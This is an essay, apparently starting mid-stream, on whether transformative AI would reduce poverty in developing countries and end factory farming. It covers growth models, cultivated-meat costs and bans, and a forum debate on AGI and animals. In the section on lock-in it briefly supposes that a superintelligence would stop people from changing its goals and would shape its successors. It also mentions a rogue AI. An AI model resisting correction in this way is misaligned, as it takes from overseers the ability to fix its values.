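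People who have access to AI may also still be unable to act on its advice. In one experiment, Indian textile firms received free, hands-on management consulting. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent, but only slowly, and most had never adopted the same practices on their own, though they were free to. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak management, poor electricity, data and skills among the obstacles to AI.

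In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren writes that many poor countries are preparing for AI that makes information abundant, for example by answering a farmer's questions over the phone, while rich countries are preparing for AI that makes intelligence abundant and does the work of lawyers, programmers and analysts. Poor countries have far less of that work to speed up, because about 57 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3 per cent in high-income ones.

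This also protects some jobs. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It also estimates that AI could make people noticeably more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 per cent in high-income ones. On these estimates, workers in developing countries are less likely to lose their jobs to AI, but their economies also gain less from automation because there is less for AI to automate.

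Almost none of the AI industry is in poor countries. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI. Other countries can use the models without building their own, as the World Bank points out, but they have to pay for them and have little say over the terms.

### Geography, institutions and trade

Economists disagree about why poor countries are poor, and what AI can do for them depends partly on who is right. Rethink Priorities compares three explanations.

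The first is geography. Heat makes people less productive, tropical diseases keep them from work and school, and tropical soils are often poor. In 1820 the average income in tropical countries was about 70 per cent of that in temperate ones, and by 1992 it was 25 per cent. AI looks most promising here, because many of these problems involve missing knowledge. It could help find drugs, breed drought-resistant crops and improve weather forecasts. Rethink Priorities cites research in which weather services by text message raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66 per cent. These gains would make life better for many people, but they may not make poor countries rich.

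The second explanation is institutions. On this view, countries stay poor when a small elite can take what others produce, because people then have little reason to invest. AI could help a fairly honest government collect taxes and detect fraud. But software that finds unpaid taxes doesn't help if the government won't collect them from its friends, and the same technology helps a repressive government watch its opponents. AI also increases demand for certain minerals, and income from these can keep repressive governments in power. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, unregulated mining of rare earths for Chinese chip-making boomed and helped pay for the regime.

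Another, slower danger is that rulers could stop needing workers if machines do the work. That need has often forced rulers to educate people and keep them healthy, and it gives workers bargaining power. Tadepalli gives the example of a fifteenth-century autocrat who can't jail all the peasants because nobody else would farm the land, until a time traveller arrives with farms that run themselves.

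Trade is the third explanation. Most countries that escaped poverty did so by moving workers from farms into factories and selling the products abroad. Low wages gave them an advantage, and their factories tended to catch up with the best in the world even where institutions were weak. If robots make shirts in Ohio as cheaply as workers make them in Ethiopia, companies have less reason to go to Ethiopia. This route was already narrowing before modern AI, since many countries were moving workers from farms into informal services instead of factories. Exporting services looks no safer. Tadepalli thinks exporting call-centre and back-office work is no longer a viable route to growth, and doubts that many countries could have followed India's example anyway.

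Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may be best at removing obstacles that aren't the main ones. That seems right for a period when AI automates a lot of work but people still run governments and companies. It is less clear for a world with superintelligence, which Rethink Priorities does not focus on.

### Growth under full automation

Economists often study automation with a model that treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. If *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labour, total output is

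*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

When machines do 30 per cent of the tasks, doubling the machinery raises output by only about 23 per cent, because there aren't enough workers to match the extra machines. When machines do 90 per cent, doubling the machinery raises output by 87 per cent. Under full automation, output doubles. Machines then make both the goods and more machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

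Estimates of how fast such an economy would grow vary widely. In one calculation, growth in a fully automated economy settles at about 18 per cent a year. Moll and Imas, quoted in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026), think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent. They argue that technology spreads slowly and that most work is physical.

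Poor countries could do badly even at the higher growth rate. In one version of the model, rich economies need 15 years to automate, and developing countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, because an economy growing at 18 per cent becomes about five times as large in ten years. They still end up much richer than they are now. Each year cut from the delay would be worth about $42.6 trillion at today's value, or more than a third of the world's annual output. At 4 to 5 per cent growth, a ten-year delay would cost them well under half of their income.

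The ten-year delay is a guess based on earlier technologies. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Low wages could make the delay longer. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, an employer in Seattle saves $15,000 a year by replacing a worker who earns $65,000, while an employer in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, loses $48,000 by replacing one who earns $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall below the wage in Lilongwe.

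Even predicting a long delay may be too optimistic, because the model assumes that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. Many countries never caught up after the industrial revolution. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* reaches a similar result from simpler assumptions. In its model, countries differ only in overall productivity, and robots are a form of capital that closely substitutes for workers. As robots improve, rich countries benefit more than poor ones, and the gap between them widens. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* warns that labour-saving AI may even reverse poor countries' gains from globalisation.

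Proenca describes how a poor country could stay poor. Investors send their money to rich countries, where automation makes it more profitable, so poor countries pay more to borrow. Their exports also earn fewer of the dollars they need to buy foreign machines. With too few machines, they produce too little to pay for more the next year. People there would still get better medicines and cheap chatbots, but most would have badly paid jobs that use little technology. Proenca calls this close to the worst case, and wants governments to help local firms buy AI-controlled machines.

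Tadepalli likes this plan because a country can import machines quickly, whereas education takes many years to produce results. But Grigorian (2026) notes in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves many governments with little to spend on AI. Tadepalli fears that heavy investment in AI will push up interest rates around the world and leave the most indebted countries unable to repay their debts. If so, AI could make some poor countries poorer before it raises anyone's income there.

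### Who would have to share the wealth?

These models mostly describe total output or average income, which can rise a lot without helping the poorest people. When countries grew by opening textile factories, much of the new income went to workers as wages, but if they grow by importing robots, the income goes first to the robots' owners. Tadepalli is fairly confident that the United States would redistribute enough of this income, but not that poor countries would.

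The amount needed to end extreme poverty is small relative to world output. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, and about 800 million people do. Giving each of them the full $3 would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and topping up their existing income to $3 would cost less. If AI raised world growth to 4 per cent, the full payment would take about a fifth of one year's increase in output.

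But the world can already afford this, and hundreds of millions of people are still extremely poor. Greater wealth would make the payments easier to afford, but it wouldn't make anyone agree to them. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that countries can already use taxes and welfare payments to share gains among their own people, and asks whether the global poor will miss out. A family in Malawi can't vote for higher taxes in the United States or China, where most of the AI industry is.

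The payments would require legislatures in those countries to send money abroad every year, or the owners of AI companies to give it away. All of Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have also committed $200 million over four years in grants, technical support and credits for using Claude, for health, education and economic mobility, where the company says markets alone won't spread AI's benefits. That four-year total is less than a four-thousandth of the $880 billion for a single year, although the programme has other aims and the founders' pledges could be worth far more.

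The governments of poor countries would also have to allow the transfers, and somebody would have to find the recipients and pay them reliably. Mobile money makes this easier than it was twenty years ago. The arrangement would still depend on donors, who can withdraw their support, as some did from HIV programs in 2025.

### Could a superintelligent economy build what is missing?

People who expect superintelligence can answer most of these objections by saying that it would supply what poor countries lack. If machines can build more machines, they can also build solar farms, roads and clinics. Robots could staff the clinics, so Malawi would not have to train more nurses first.

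Sceptics answer that electricity has been useful for 140 years and 600 million Africans still don't have it. This is a good reason to doubt that usefulness alone brings investment. But past power projects needed expensive equipment, skilled engineers and customers who could pay. If robots could make and install solar panels for almost nothing, all of these obstacles would shrink, and the history of electricity would be much weaker evidence about future investment.

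If the economy grew very rapidly, fewer people would also have to agree to pay. In an economy a hundred times as large as today's, the $880 billion would be less than 0.01 per cent of output. One generous government or a few very rich donors could pay it alone. This is the best argument that AI could end extreme poverty even if most of its owners don't care about the poor.

Ending poverty and disease with transformative AI would still require at least one AI owner who cares about doing so, and a government that lets the help in. A regime that is funded by mineral exports and uses AI to watch its citizens might prefer to keep them poor and dependent. Outsiders could overrule it, but they would have to take over part of another country's government, and few people would want AI companies or foreign powers to do that routinely.

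Even if all this goes well, it may take years. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so a ten-year delay would mean about six million deaths at the present rate.

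## Would cheap cultivated meat end factory farming?

People kill about 1.4 billion land animals a week for food, according to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*. That is more than 70 billion a year, most of them chickens. These figures exclude farmed fish and shrimp, which probably outnumber the land animals. In the United States, more than 99 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, according to an estimate in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Lab-grown meat should replace farm animals as food*.

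*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts an exchange between Dwarkesh Patel and Lewis Bollard, who wrote a newsletter on farmed animals for the funder Open Philanthropy. Patel asked whether advocates were just making conditions more tolerable until AI solved the problem. Bollard answered that better technology might make farming even more intensive, and that cultural and political barriers would remain even if AGI invented excellent substitutes for meat.

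### Where cultivated meat stands in 2026

To make cultivated meat, a company takes a few cells from an animal and grows them in a steel tank, called a bioreactor, in a liquid containing nutrients and proteins that make the cells multiply. Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, put the liquid's share of operating costs at roughly 55 to 95 per cent. Its price has fallen substantially. The British company Meatly reports paying 22 pence a litre, and the American company Clever Carnivore claims 7 cents. But companies have reasons to quote low figures, and a cheaper liquid may not save money if the cells need more of it for each kilogram of meat. A widely cited 2021 analysis estimated a production cost of $37 a kilogram at an output of 100 million kilograms a year. Moulange and McAuliffe found no published data from a commercial-scale plant that would show which figures are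 right.

Tanks are getting cheaper too. Meatly has tested a 320-litre tank that cost £12,500, while the usual price can be £250,000. But the industry has hardly any large plants. Believer Meats built one that could make 12 million kilograms a year, but the company sought bankruptcy protection in December 2025, allegedly still owing $34 million for the building work. The world produces roughly 360 million tonnes of meat a year, so replacing it all would take about 30,000 such plants.

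Investors put about $1 billion into cultivated meat in 2021 and $74 million in 2025. Part of the fall was a correction after an unusually good year for start-ups. But AI companies also took about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, so the AI boom may be slowing cultivated meat for now, even though many people expect AI to deliver it eventually.

A few places allow sales of cultivated meat. In November 2026 Upside Foods launched its chicken in California restaurants (Protein Report, *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants*, 2026). Britain so far allows cultivated meat only in pet food, and regulators there approved a second company's product, also in November (Protein Report, *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food*, 2026). Under a new trade deal with the European Union, Britain will keep doing its own safety assessments, which Astley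 (2026) welcomes in *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*. The EU has not approved any cultivated meat.

Eight American states, home to about a fifth of Americans, have banned the sale of cultivated meat, five permanently and three for a fixed period. Italy and Hungary have also banned it. A federal appeals court ruled that national meat-inspection law does not override Florida's ban, a decision likely to encourage other states, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). Upside and another company are still fighting the Texas ban in court, arguing that the ban protects the state's cattle industry from outside competition. In Arizona, a proposed ban failed in 2026 and the state required labels instead, according to Giddens's *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'* (2026).

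### Three forecasts: 56, 32 and 99 per cent

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80 per cent chance that somebody develops the technology and a 70 per cent chance that it then displaces factory farming, for a combined chance of 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7). Adding a little for other ways factory farming might end brings the estimate to about 60 per cent.

One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum keeps the 80 per cent, assuming transformative AI arrives, but cuts the other figure to 40 per cent, which makes the product 32 per cent. The writer admits that these figures are impressions, and assumes that humans as we know them will still exist.

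Comparing the numbers understates the disagreement, because the 40 per cent is the chance that cultivated meat, or some other method without living animals, provides most of the world's meat. Even then, tens of billions of animals could still be on farms. The writers differ because they expect different things of shoppers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people may come to trust cultivated meat once it exists, as they did with computers. The forum writer expects AI to make ordinary meat very cheap as well, so that people will buy whichever they prefer, and sees little sign that they will prefer cultivated meat.

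Another participant in the debate is reportedly about 99 per cent sure that transformative AI will end factory farming. This participant expects digital minds to take over most of the economy and to have far better uses for matter and energy than raising animals to feed people. Cultivated meat plays little part in this reasoning. Someone on the forum illustrated the idea with a company that wants to mine Venus. The company could send robots, which don't eat meat, or make the planet habitable for human miners.

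Efficiency alone wouldn't necessarily end factory farming, because people could already save a great deal of land and energy by eating soybeans instead of feeding them to animals. Some AI safety researchers who expect digital minds to dominate also think a minority of biological humans will remain, much as the Amish do today.

The 99 per cent forecast therefore requires near-certainty that digital minds will replace biological people. If factory farming is sure to end with that replacement and has a 32 per cent chance of ending without it, someone would have to be 98.5 per cent sure of the replacement to be 99 per cent sure that factory farming will end. If they gave the replacement a 50 per cent chance, the total would be 66 per cent. None of these forecasts gives a date for the end of factory farming.

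### Would it be cheaper than a chicken?

The writer who gave 32 per cent points out that AI would make animal farming cheaper for the same reasons it might make cultivated meat cheap. People who expect cheap cultivated meat usually imagine robots running the plants and building the tanks, but robots could also work in the barns. New buildings would cost less, and breeders would understand livestock genetics better. Once labour and equipment cost almost nothing, most of the remaining cost of either kind of meat is the crops that feed the animals or the cells.

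Cultivated meat then has an advantage only because animals waste some of their feed. A chicken uses energy to move around and grow bones. On one estimate, it turns 0.40 kilograms of protein in its feed into 0.13 kilograms in its meat, or about a third. If cells wasted nothing, cultivated chicken might eventually cost a third as much as farmed chicken. Cultivated beef could save more, especially on the expensive cuts. But shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they grow, so cultivated shrimp may never be cheaper than farmed ones. That would be bad for animals, because a tonne of shrimp contains far more individuals than a tonne of beef.

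Even a threefold difference in price may be too small for rich people to notice. Someone who gets 30 grams of protein a day from chicken eats about 11 kilograms of it a year. If plant protein costs $1 a kilogram, the protein in the chickens' feed costs about $34, while the protein needed to grow the same amount of cultivated chicken costs at least $11. A family that struggles to buy food would care about saving $23 a year, but a millionaire wouldn't.

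If AI makes most people rich, low prices will have much less effect on what they eat. If growth is slower, price will matter more, but the robots and cheap tanks will probably arrive later too. Experts told Moulange and McAuliffe that in today's market cultivated meat must cost no more than ordinary meat to succeed.

### What shoppers want

Most people in the United States and Britain say they would try cultivated meat, but only about 13 per cent say they would prefer it to ordinary meat. Among Americans who were unlikely to try it, 37 per cent said they preferred conventional meat, 36 per cent thought cultivated meat wasn't natural and 26 per cent wanted to help farmers. A lower price wouldn't remove any of these objections. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) also cites doubts about safety and whether the product is halal.

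Surveys are weak evidence about a product that hardly anyone has bought. In hypothetical choices, 59 per cent of the meals people picked contained no meat, but in actual sales the figure was 36 per cent, so people may overstate their willingness to give up meat. Two other studies are more encouraging. Tasters in one experiment ate two ordinary burgers and ranked the one they believed was cultivated higher for taste. In the other study, a hundred people who had bought cultivated chicken in Singapore rated their willingness to eat it again at 4.41 out of 5, although they had signed up in advance and were probably keen already. Neither study measured whether people ate less ordinary meat afterwards, which is what would help animals.

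Rich shoppers would have a reason to switch if cultivated meat tasted better. Bollard's older newsletter, *What could AI mean for animals?*, argues that animals' bodies limit how far AI can improve farming, while someone designing meat from cells could arrange them in ways evolution never tried. If this is right, the 70 per cent figure looks more reasonable than the 40 per cent one. The idea is speculative, because companies still struggle to copy an ordinary steak.

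### Producers may switch first

Meat companies might adopt cultivated meat before shoppers ask for it. Cells in a sealed tank don't catch bird flu, which was spreading in American dairy herds in November 2026, and cultivated meat doesn't pass through a slaughterhouse, where gut bacteria can get onto it. Large companies could also patent their methods and adjust production more quickly when demand changes. Supporters argue that these companies have little money invested in the farms themselves, so they would lose less than farmers would. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading* (Scott-Reid, 2025) found that even some ranchers oppose bans on cultivated meat.

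This is a serious reply to the survey evidence, because a company that makes nuggets or pet food can change its ingredients without first winning over everyone who dislikes the idea. But AI good enough to perfect cultivated meat could probably also prevent most disease on ordinary farms. Tanks have hygiene problems too, since any bacteria that get in will grow well in the warm, nutrient-rich liquid. The advantage for producers may therefore shrink in the same way as the price difference.

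### Permission to sell it

A forum analysis from March 2026 describes what else would have to go right, starting with somebody choosing to use AGI on the problem. If computing power is plentiful, cultivated meat companies can use their own AI systems. If a few governments or companies control the best systems, cultivated meat has to compete for access with cancer research, national security and more profitable uses, such as making factory farms more efficient. An AI that chose its own priorities might ignore the problem if it gave little weight to animals. AI could also weaken the political case for cultivated meat by solving climate change another way, for example through cheap clean energy.

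Regulatory approval is a separate obstacle. At a conference in March 2026, company leaders had to choose between fast-track approval, a 100,000-litre tank and a huge fall in the cost of the growth liquid. Most chose approval. AI can already help prepare safety applications and find gaps in them. Moulange and McAuliffe guess that, on optimistic assumptions, AI could cut 6 to 12 months from a process that takes about two and a half years. Officials would still have to take responsibility for the decision, and they would receive more applications as science sped up. In the EU, a company that changes its cells or its growth liquid may have to apply again, so if an AI kept improving the recipe, the company could have to wait for permission to use each new version.

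The EU's voting rules make political opposition particularly powerful. Four or more countries with over 35 per cent of the EU's population can block an approval. Italy, Hungary, Romania, France and Austria have each banned cultivated meat, considered a ban or raised concerns about it, and together they have about 37 per cent. If cultivated meat became a real threat to farmers, more governments might oppose it. But bans would become more expensive to keep as jobs and investment went elsewhere. One commenter thinks European governments would eventually find it easier to subsidise farmers than to keep a cheaper product off the market.

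The forum analysis gives example probabilities of 95 per cent for the science, 85 for manufacturing, 50 for faster regulators, 40 for weaker political opposition and 70 for consumers, which multiply to about 11 per cent. This is not meant as a forecast, and critics objected that the steps influence one another and that countries can pass and repeal bans for decades before the matter settles. Without the regulatory and political steps, which determine whether the meat can be sold, the same figures give 57 per cent, almost exactly what Bentham's Bulldog got.

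It also matters for people choosing what to work on. AI is best at the scientific part, so it may undercut the work of a researcher who tests growth liquids by hand, although a shortage of shared data is holding it back. AI currently does little about bans, so Moulange and McAuliffe expect work on regulation, politics and consumers to become relatively more neglected. Their advice assumes that governments still function much as they do now, and they warn that transformative AI within a few years could make it out of date.

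### AI on farms today

Farmers already use AI, and some of it could help animals. On a large farm, one worker may be responsible for thousands of animals and can't check each one. Microphones and software from AudioT pick up chickens' distress calls, and another system detects when a sow is about to crush her piglets and prompts her to move. Cameras in Dutch slaughterhouses monitor how workers treat the animals.

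Other systems only raise output. Bollard describes Microsoft software that helped a shrimp producer get 50 per cent more from each acre, presumably by crowding the shrimp. IBM built a tool to choose the best weight at which to slaughter pigs. Better data may also help breeders produce chickens that grow even faster, beyond what their bodies can bear.

Whether this makes animals' lives better or worse depends on what farmers do with the savings. Optimists argue that breeding and feeding have already pushed animals close to their biological limits, so AI can't raise their output much further, while better monitoring would catch illness and heat stress early. Sceptics answer that antibiotics also kept animals healthier, but farmers used them to pack more animals into each building, and an AI system that prevents outbreaks could have the same effect. The evidence so far comes mostly from single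 products and companies' own claims. The history of antibiotics favours the sceptics, at least where no law limits crowding. Monitoring also can't do much about suffering that comes from breeding. For example, the parent birds of meat chickens are constantly hungry because farmers restrict their feed to stop them growing too fast.

### Could a rich world afford humane farms?

Factory farms treat animals badly largely because treating them well costs money. If AI made people ten times as rich and the cost of giving a hen more space stayed the same, that cost would be a tenth as large relative to their income. The writer who gave 32 per cent considers this the more hopeful route because it doesn't require people to accept cultivated meat or become more moral. Many people already care about animals a little, and that might be enough once treating them well takes up very little of people's income.

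Bollard is less hopeful about wealth alone. He writes that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over, and that the industry won't even pay for fire sprinklers. Richer people also tend to eat more meat, so a sudden rise in incomes could put many more animals on farms before conditions improved. Some campaigners doubt that factory farming could ever give animals good lives, since its whole purpose is to produce as much as possible at the lowest cost.

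Recent reforms suggest that farming won't change unless somebody pushes for it. Egg producers can use a technology that identifies male chicks before they hatch, so that they needn't kill them afterwards. Bollard's older newsletter listed it among the technologies the industry had largely shunned. In his later *Not inevitable, not impossible*, he reports that producers use it for 28 per cent of hens in the EU, after advocates helped get it started. Advocates also won the company pledges and laws that have got 47 per cent of American hens and 62 per cent of European ones out of cages. A larger share of hens is still caged in America, even though Americans are richer than Europeans on average.

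## If AI goes well for people, does it go well for animals?

What happens to animals depends on what people want, who has power, and what meat costs. From 23 to 29 March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." Tremlett (2026) announced the debate in *AGI & Animals Debate Week* and invited anyone with a Forum account to vote by placing a marker on a scale from disagreement to agreement.

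Slightly more voters disagreed than agreed. Tremlett (2026) posted the final chart in *AGI & Animals*, and the commenter Steven Rouk saw clusters of votes at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap at "mostly agree". The voters were Forum users who chose to take part, so the result shows little about what the public or AI researchers think. The scale also confused people. The announcement defined "probably" as a 70 per cent chance, and Michael Dickens, who had put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70 per cent, wondered whether that meant voting in the exact middle.

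Tremlett deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined, and the commenter Peter Wildeford pointed out that the statement has two possible meanings. The first is that whatever makes AI go well for people also makes it go well for animals. Somebody thinking of leaving animal advocacy for AI safety needs to know whether that is true. The second is that if AI has gone well for people, for whatever reason, animals are probably doing well too. This matters more to somebody who wants to know whether factory farms will still exist to campaign against. Wildeford was more hopeful about the second, because a rich society that lives largely in computers or in space would have little economic use for factory farms.

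### Would wiser or richer people stop the cruelty?

Some optimists expect animals to do well mainly because wealth will make kindness to them cost almost nothing. The commenter OscarD pointed out that more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok late to the debate* adds that if people become extremely rich and share just 1 per cent of their abundance with animals, animals will have extreme abundance too.

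But people cause most of the suffering of farmed animals, and giving money to help other animals doesn't stop it. Someone can give 1 per cent of their income to a sanctuary for rescued hens and still eat chicken every day. The argument works only if people spend the money on ending or replacing the farms.

Other optimists expect AI to improve people's moral judgement, or to have better judgement of its own. Several voters imagined a superintelligence that does what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, a goal that AI researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. One of them, Camille, struggled to imagine such a process reaching the wrong conclusions about animals. But Camille also thought this future implausible, since no AI company seems to be working towards it.

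The most common reason for disagreeing was that past technological progress, in the form of industrialisation, made people much better off but also led to factory farming. Erich Grunewald accepted this but thought the pattern could reverse. In his view, attitudes to animals have improved, and pets and working animals probably live better than they used to, but technology has cut the price of meat faster than attitudes have changed. He argued that farmers are now running out of ways to make meat cheaper or tastier, while alternatives to meat have a lot of room to improve. He compared this with the industrial revolution, which may have left many workers worse off at first but later made them much better off.

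The comparison leaves out that workers' lives improved partly because they could strike and many eventually won the vote. Hens can't strike or vote, so they depend entirely on people willing to act for them.

### AI that gives people what they want now

Pessimists think the most likely way for AI to go well for people would be bad for animals. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who researches strategy for a wild animal welfare organisation, expects AI in that scenario to have roughly the values of an average person today. People say in surveys that they care about farmed animals, but their purchases suggest they don't care much. They show even less concern for rats and flies.

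AI developers have mostly not made animals a priority. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. Of about 70 university courses on AI or computer ethics, none covered AI's effects on animals. Anthropic has since added animal welfare to the written principles it uses to train Claude.

Elif Özdemir argued that people who worry about AI should find this pessimism familiar. They don't assume that greater intelligence will make an AI treat people well, so they shouldn't assume that greater capability will make people treat animals well. People also have a much worse record with animals than AI has with people.

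Even an AI that serves animal lovers could do harm. One voter imagined owners who want a digital copy of their dead dog to keep them company. An AI developing the product might run 100,000 copies of dogs' brains to test which changes work, and many of the copies might suffer. The owners would never see the tests, just as few shoppers see inside a chicken shed.

The weak point in the pessimists' argument is that most people want meat but don't particularly want an animal to suffer for it. An AI could satisfy them without farms if they accepted a substitute. Preserving present values would therefore keep factory farms open only if enough people insisted on meat from animals, or if something else kept the farms going after people stopped caring where their meat came from.

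### How bad treatment could become permanent

Lock-in happens when a decision or state of affairs during the AI transition becomes very hard to reverse. It could start with training. Companies train AI models on text people wrote, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, so the models pick up common attitudes, including the idea that a dog matters more than a pig.

For now, AI models' attitudes toward animals should be fairly easy to change, because companies replace their models often and can train the next one differently. The attitudes may still persist if developers copy old guidelines or train new models on the answers of old ones. A superintelligence could make them last much longer, because an AI with a goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. If it also designed its successors, its attitude toward animals might never change. But competition could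 matter more than values. A farmer who cares about hens still has to sell eggs at a price people will pay, and so would an AI running the farm.

Two researchers who advised the charity Anima International on AI worry that laws could keep animal farms in business after demand has gone. The US Department of Agriculture already buys some surplus farm products. If lawmakers greatly expanded such a programme and had AI enforce it, farms could go on raising animals that nobody eats. Such laws can last a long time because farmers would fight to keep them and nobody else would notice the cost, especially in a very rich country. But the government could pay farmers the same amount to raise no animals, and most farmers would have little reason to refuse. A law that keeps these farms going might therefore last for decades, but it seems unlikely to last for centuries.

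The researchers also worry about international agreements that protect "historical practices", because a chicken company could claim a protection that negotiators might have meant for reindeer herders. Rules meant to help animals can also cause problems. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which has no legal force, would give every being a right not to have its genes altered in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. One of the researchers thinks making this right permanent would be a mistake, because it could stop scientists from altering farmed animals to feel less pain.

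Treaties can last for decades, as the Outer Space Treaty has, because many governments have to agree to change them. But a treaty that allowed factory farming wouldn't require anyone to do it, so it would preserve the practice only while some people still wanted it.

Space settlement could make the problem much larger. Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, thinks people who settle other planets are more likely to take factory farms with them than wild nature. Several commenters disagreed because feeding crops to animals wastes energy and materials that settlers would badly need. One said that people able to build an interstellar ship would not still carry cows to make cheese.

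The case for expecting wild animals in space is stronger. Settlers might want living ecosystems to maintain a breathable atmosphere, or because they love nature. Jo_, another commenter, put the chance of a rogue AI spreading animals to other planets at 0.1 per cent or less, and thought an AI friendly to people was at least ten times as likely to do it. These figures are guesses, and Jo_ still considered the outcome fairly unlikely. But it would be extremely hard to undo, because wild animals breed without anyone's help and a planet around another star would take years to reach even at the speed of light.

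### Can factory farms outlast transformative AI?

The supporter of animal advocacy who expects AGI to replace campaigners too thinks many of these worries about farming are misplaced, because they don't find it plausible that factory farms would exist alongside transformative AI. Machines that could build copies of themselves and spread through space would easily be able to grow meat for less than it costs to raise a chicken.

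The claim is too strong if transformative AI only has to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Factory farming developed in the world the industrial revolution created, and AI could change work and incomes just as much while people kept eating chicken. The contributor means superintelligence, which they expect soon after AI reaches human ability.

Even people who expect a very strange future may give farms a non-negligible chance of surviving. In an earlier forum discussion, one reader estimated a 50 per cent chance that everyone will be dead by 2050, 15 per cent that people will have become digital minds or something similar, 15 per cent that they will eat completely different food and 15 per cent that AGI won't have arrived. That leaves about 5 per cent for futures in which AGI has arrived and people still eat much as they do now.

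The debate was about futures in which AI arrives and people do well, which leaves out the 50 per cent in which everyone dies and the 15 per cent without AGI. Futures with familiar food make up 5 of the remaining 35 per cent, or one in seven, which is further from "no plausible world" than 5 per cent sounds. This reader thought a half-normal future very unlikely, and someone less sure of that would get a higher figure.

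The researchers who advised Anima International expect farmed animals to lose their economic value, as oxen did after the tractor and messenger pigeons did after the telegraph. They think sentiment would then be the main reason to keep animals. Sentiment can keep many animals in use. People in rich countries still keep millions of horses for riding and racing, though few need one for transport. Some people might also want chicken from a real bird because that's what they ate as children, even if a perfect copy were cheaper.

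AI could help such preferences survive. Traditions often fade because young people meet outsiders and old people die. An AI safety researcher has described how a religious community could use AI to write thousands of novels that fit its beliefs, teach its children without mentioning evolution, and filter everything they read. If nobody needed a job, the children would lose little by staying apart from the rest of society. If medicine also stopped ageing, the founders could stay in charge. The researcher imagines Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

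A community that saw eating meat as part of its identity could preserve that too. This could happen only if AI does not take over, power and wealth stay fairly widely spread, and governments let such communities shut out the rest of the world. Even if only 1 per cent of today's population kept eating as people do now, farmers would kill more than 700 million land animals a year for them. But people who care about tradition might prefer meat from old-fashioned farms, which could treat animals better.

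Superintelligence would probably end factory farming as a profitable industry that feeds most of the world, but it is much less certain to close every factory farm, or to close them quickly.

### Wild animals and the 30 per cent estimate

Nearly all animals are wild already, especially if insects count. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of the young soon starve, fall ill or get eaten. Some philosophers conclude that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, while others think nobody knows enough to say. Eckerström Liedholm is very uncertain but leans slightly towards the first view.

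Eckerström Liedholm puts the chance that AI goes well for animals, if it goes well for people, at about 30 per cent. The figure depends heavily on his definitions. He counts AI as going well for people if they are at least as well off as they are today, so a mediocre future qualifies. He counts it as going well for animals only if their good experiences outweigh their bad ones and the ratio is meaningfully better than today's. He considers it plausible that AGI would eventually make animal farming obsolete, but even closing every factory farm might not meet this standard, because wild animals might go on suffering as before.

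He started from 50 per cent, as someone with no information might, and lowered the figure because most of the evidence seemed discouraging. If AGI arrives in roughly 5 to 25 years, people have little time to start caring about wild animals before their values get locked in. He sees two main ways for things to go well. People's values could keep improving after AGI arrives, or animals' lives could get better by accident, for example because the species that thrive happen to have better lives.

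He also points out that the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. The number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, but people could put animals on a huge number of planets or create them in computer simulations. Even a small chance of this can outweigh the possible gains. But anyone who thinks wild animals mostly enjoy their lives could use the same numbers to argue for spreading them.

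An AI that cares about animals could also go badly wrong. Tiny sea creatures called copepods are so numerous that an AI that simply added up everyone's welfare might sacrifice all of humanity to make the copepods slightly better off. Eckerström Liedholm therefore doesn't want developers to build a strong commitment of this kind into an AGI.

The case for leaving a problem to AI is in some ways strongest for wild animals. People have few safe ways to help them now, and a superintelligence might understand an ecosystem well enough to reduce disease or hunger without causing worse problems. But it would do so only if whoever was in charge wanted it to, and hardly anyone wants that today. Persuading people that wild animals' suffering matters could therefore become more valuable as AI improves. Wild Animal Initiative, where Eckerström Liedholm works, describes its ideas about preparing for AI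 as very early-stage.

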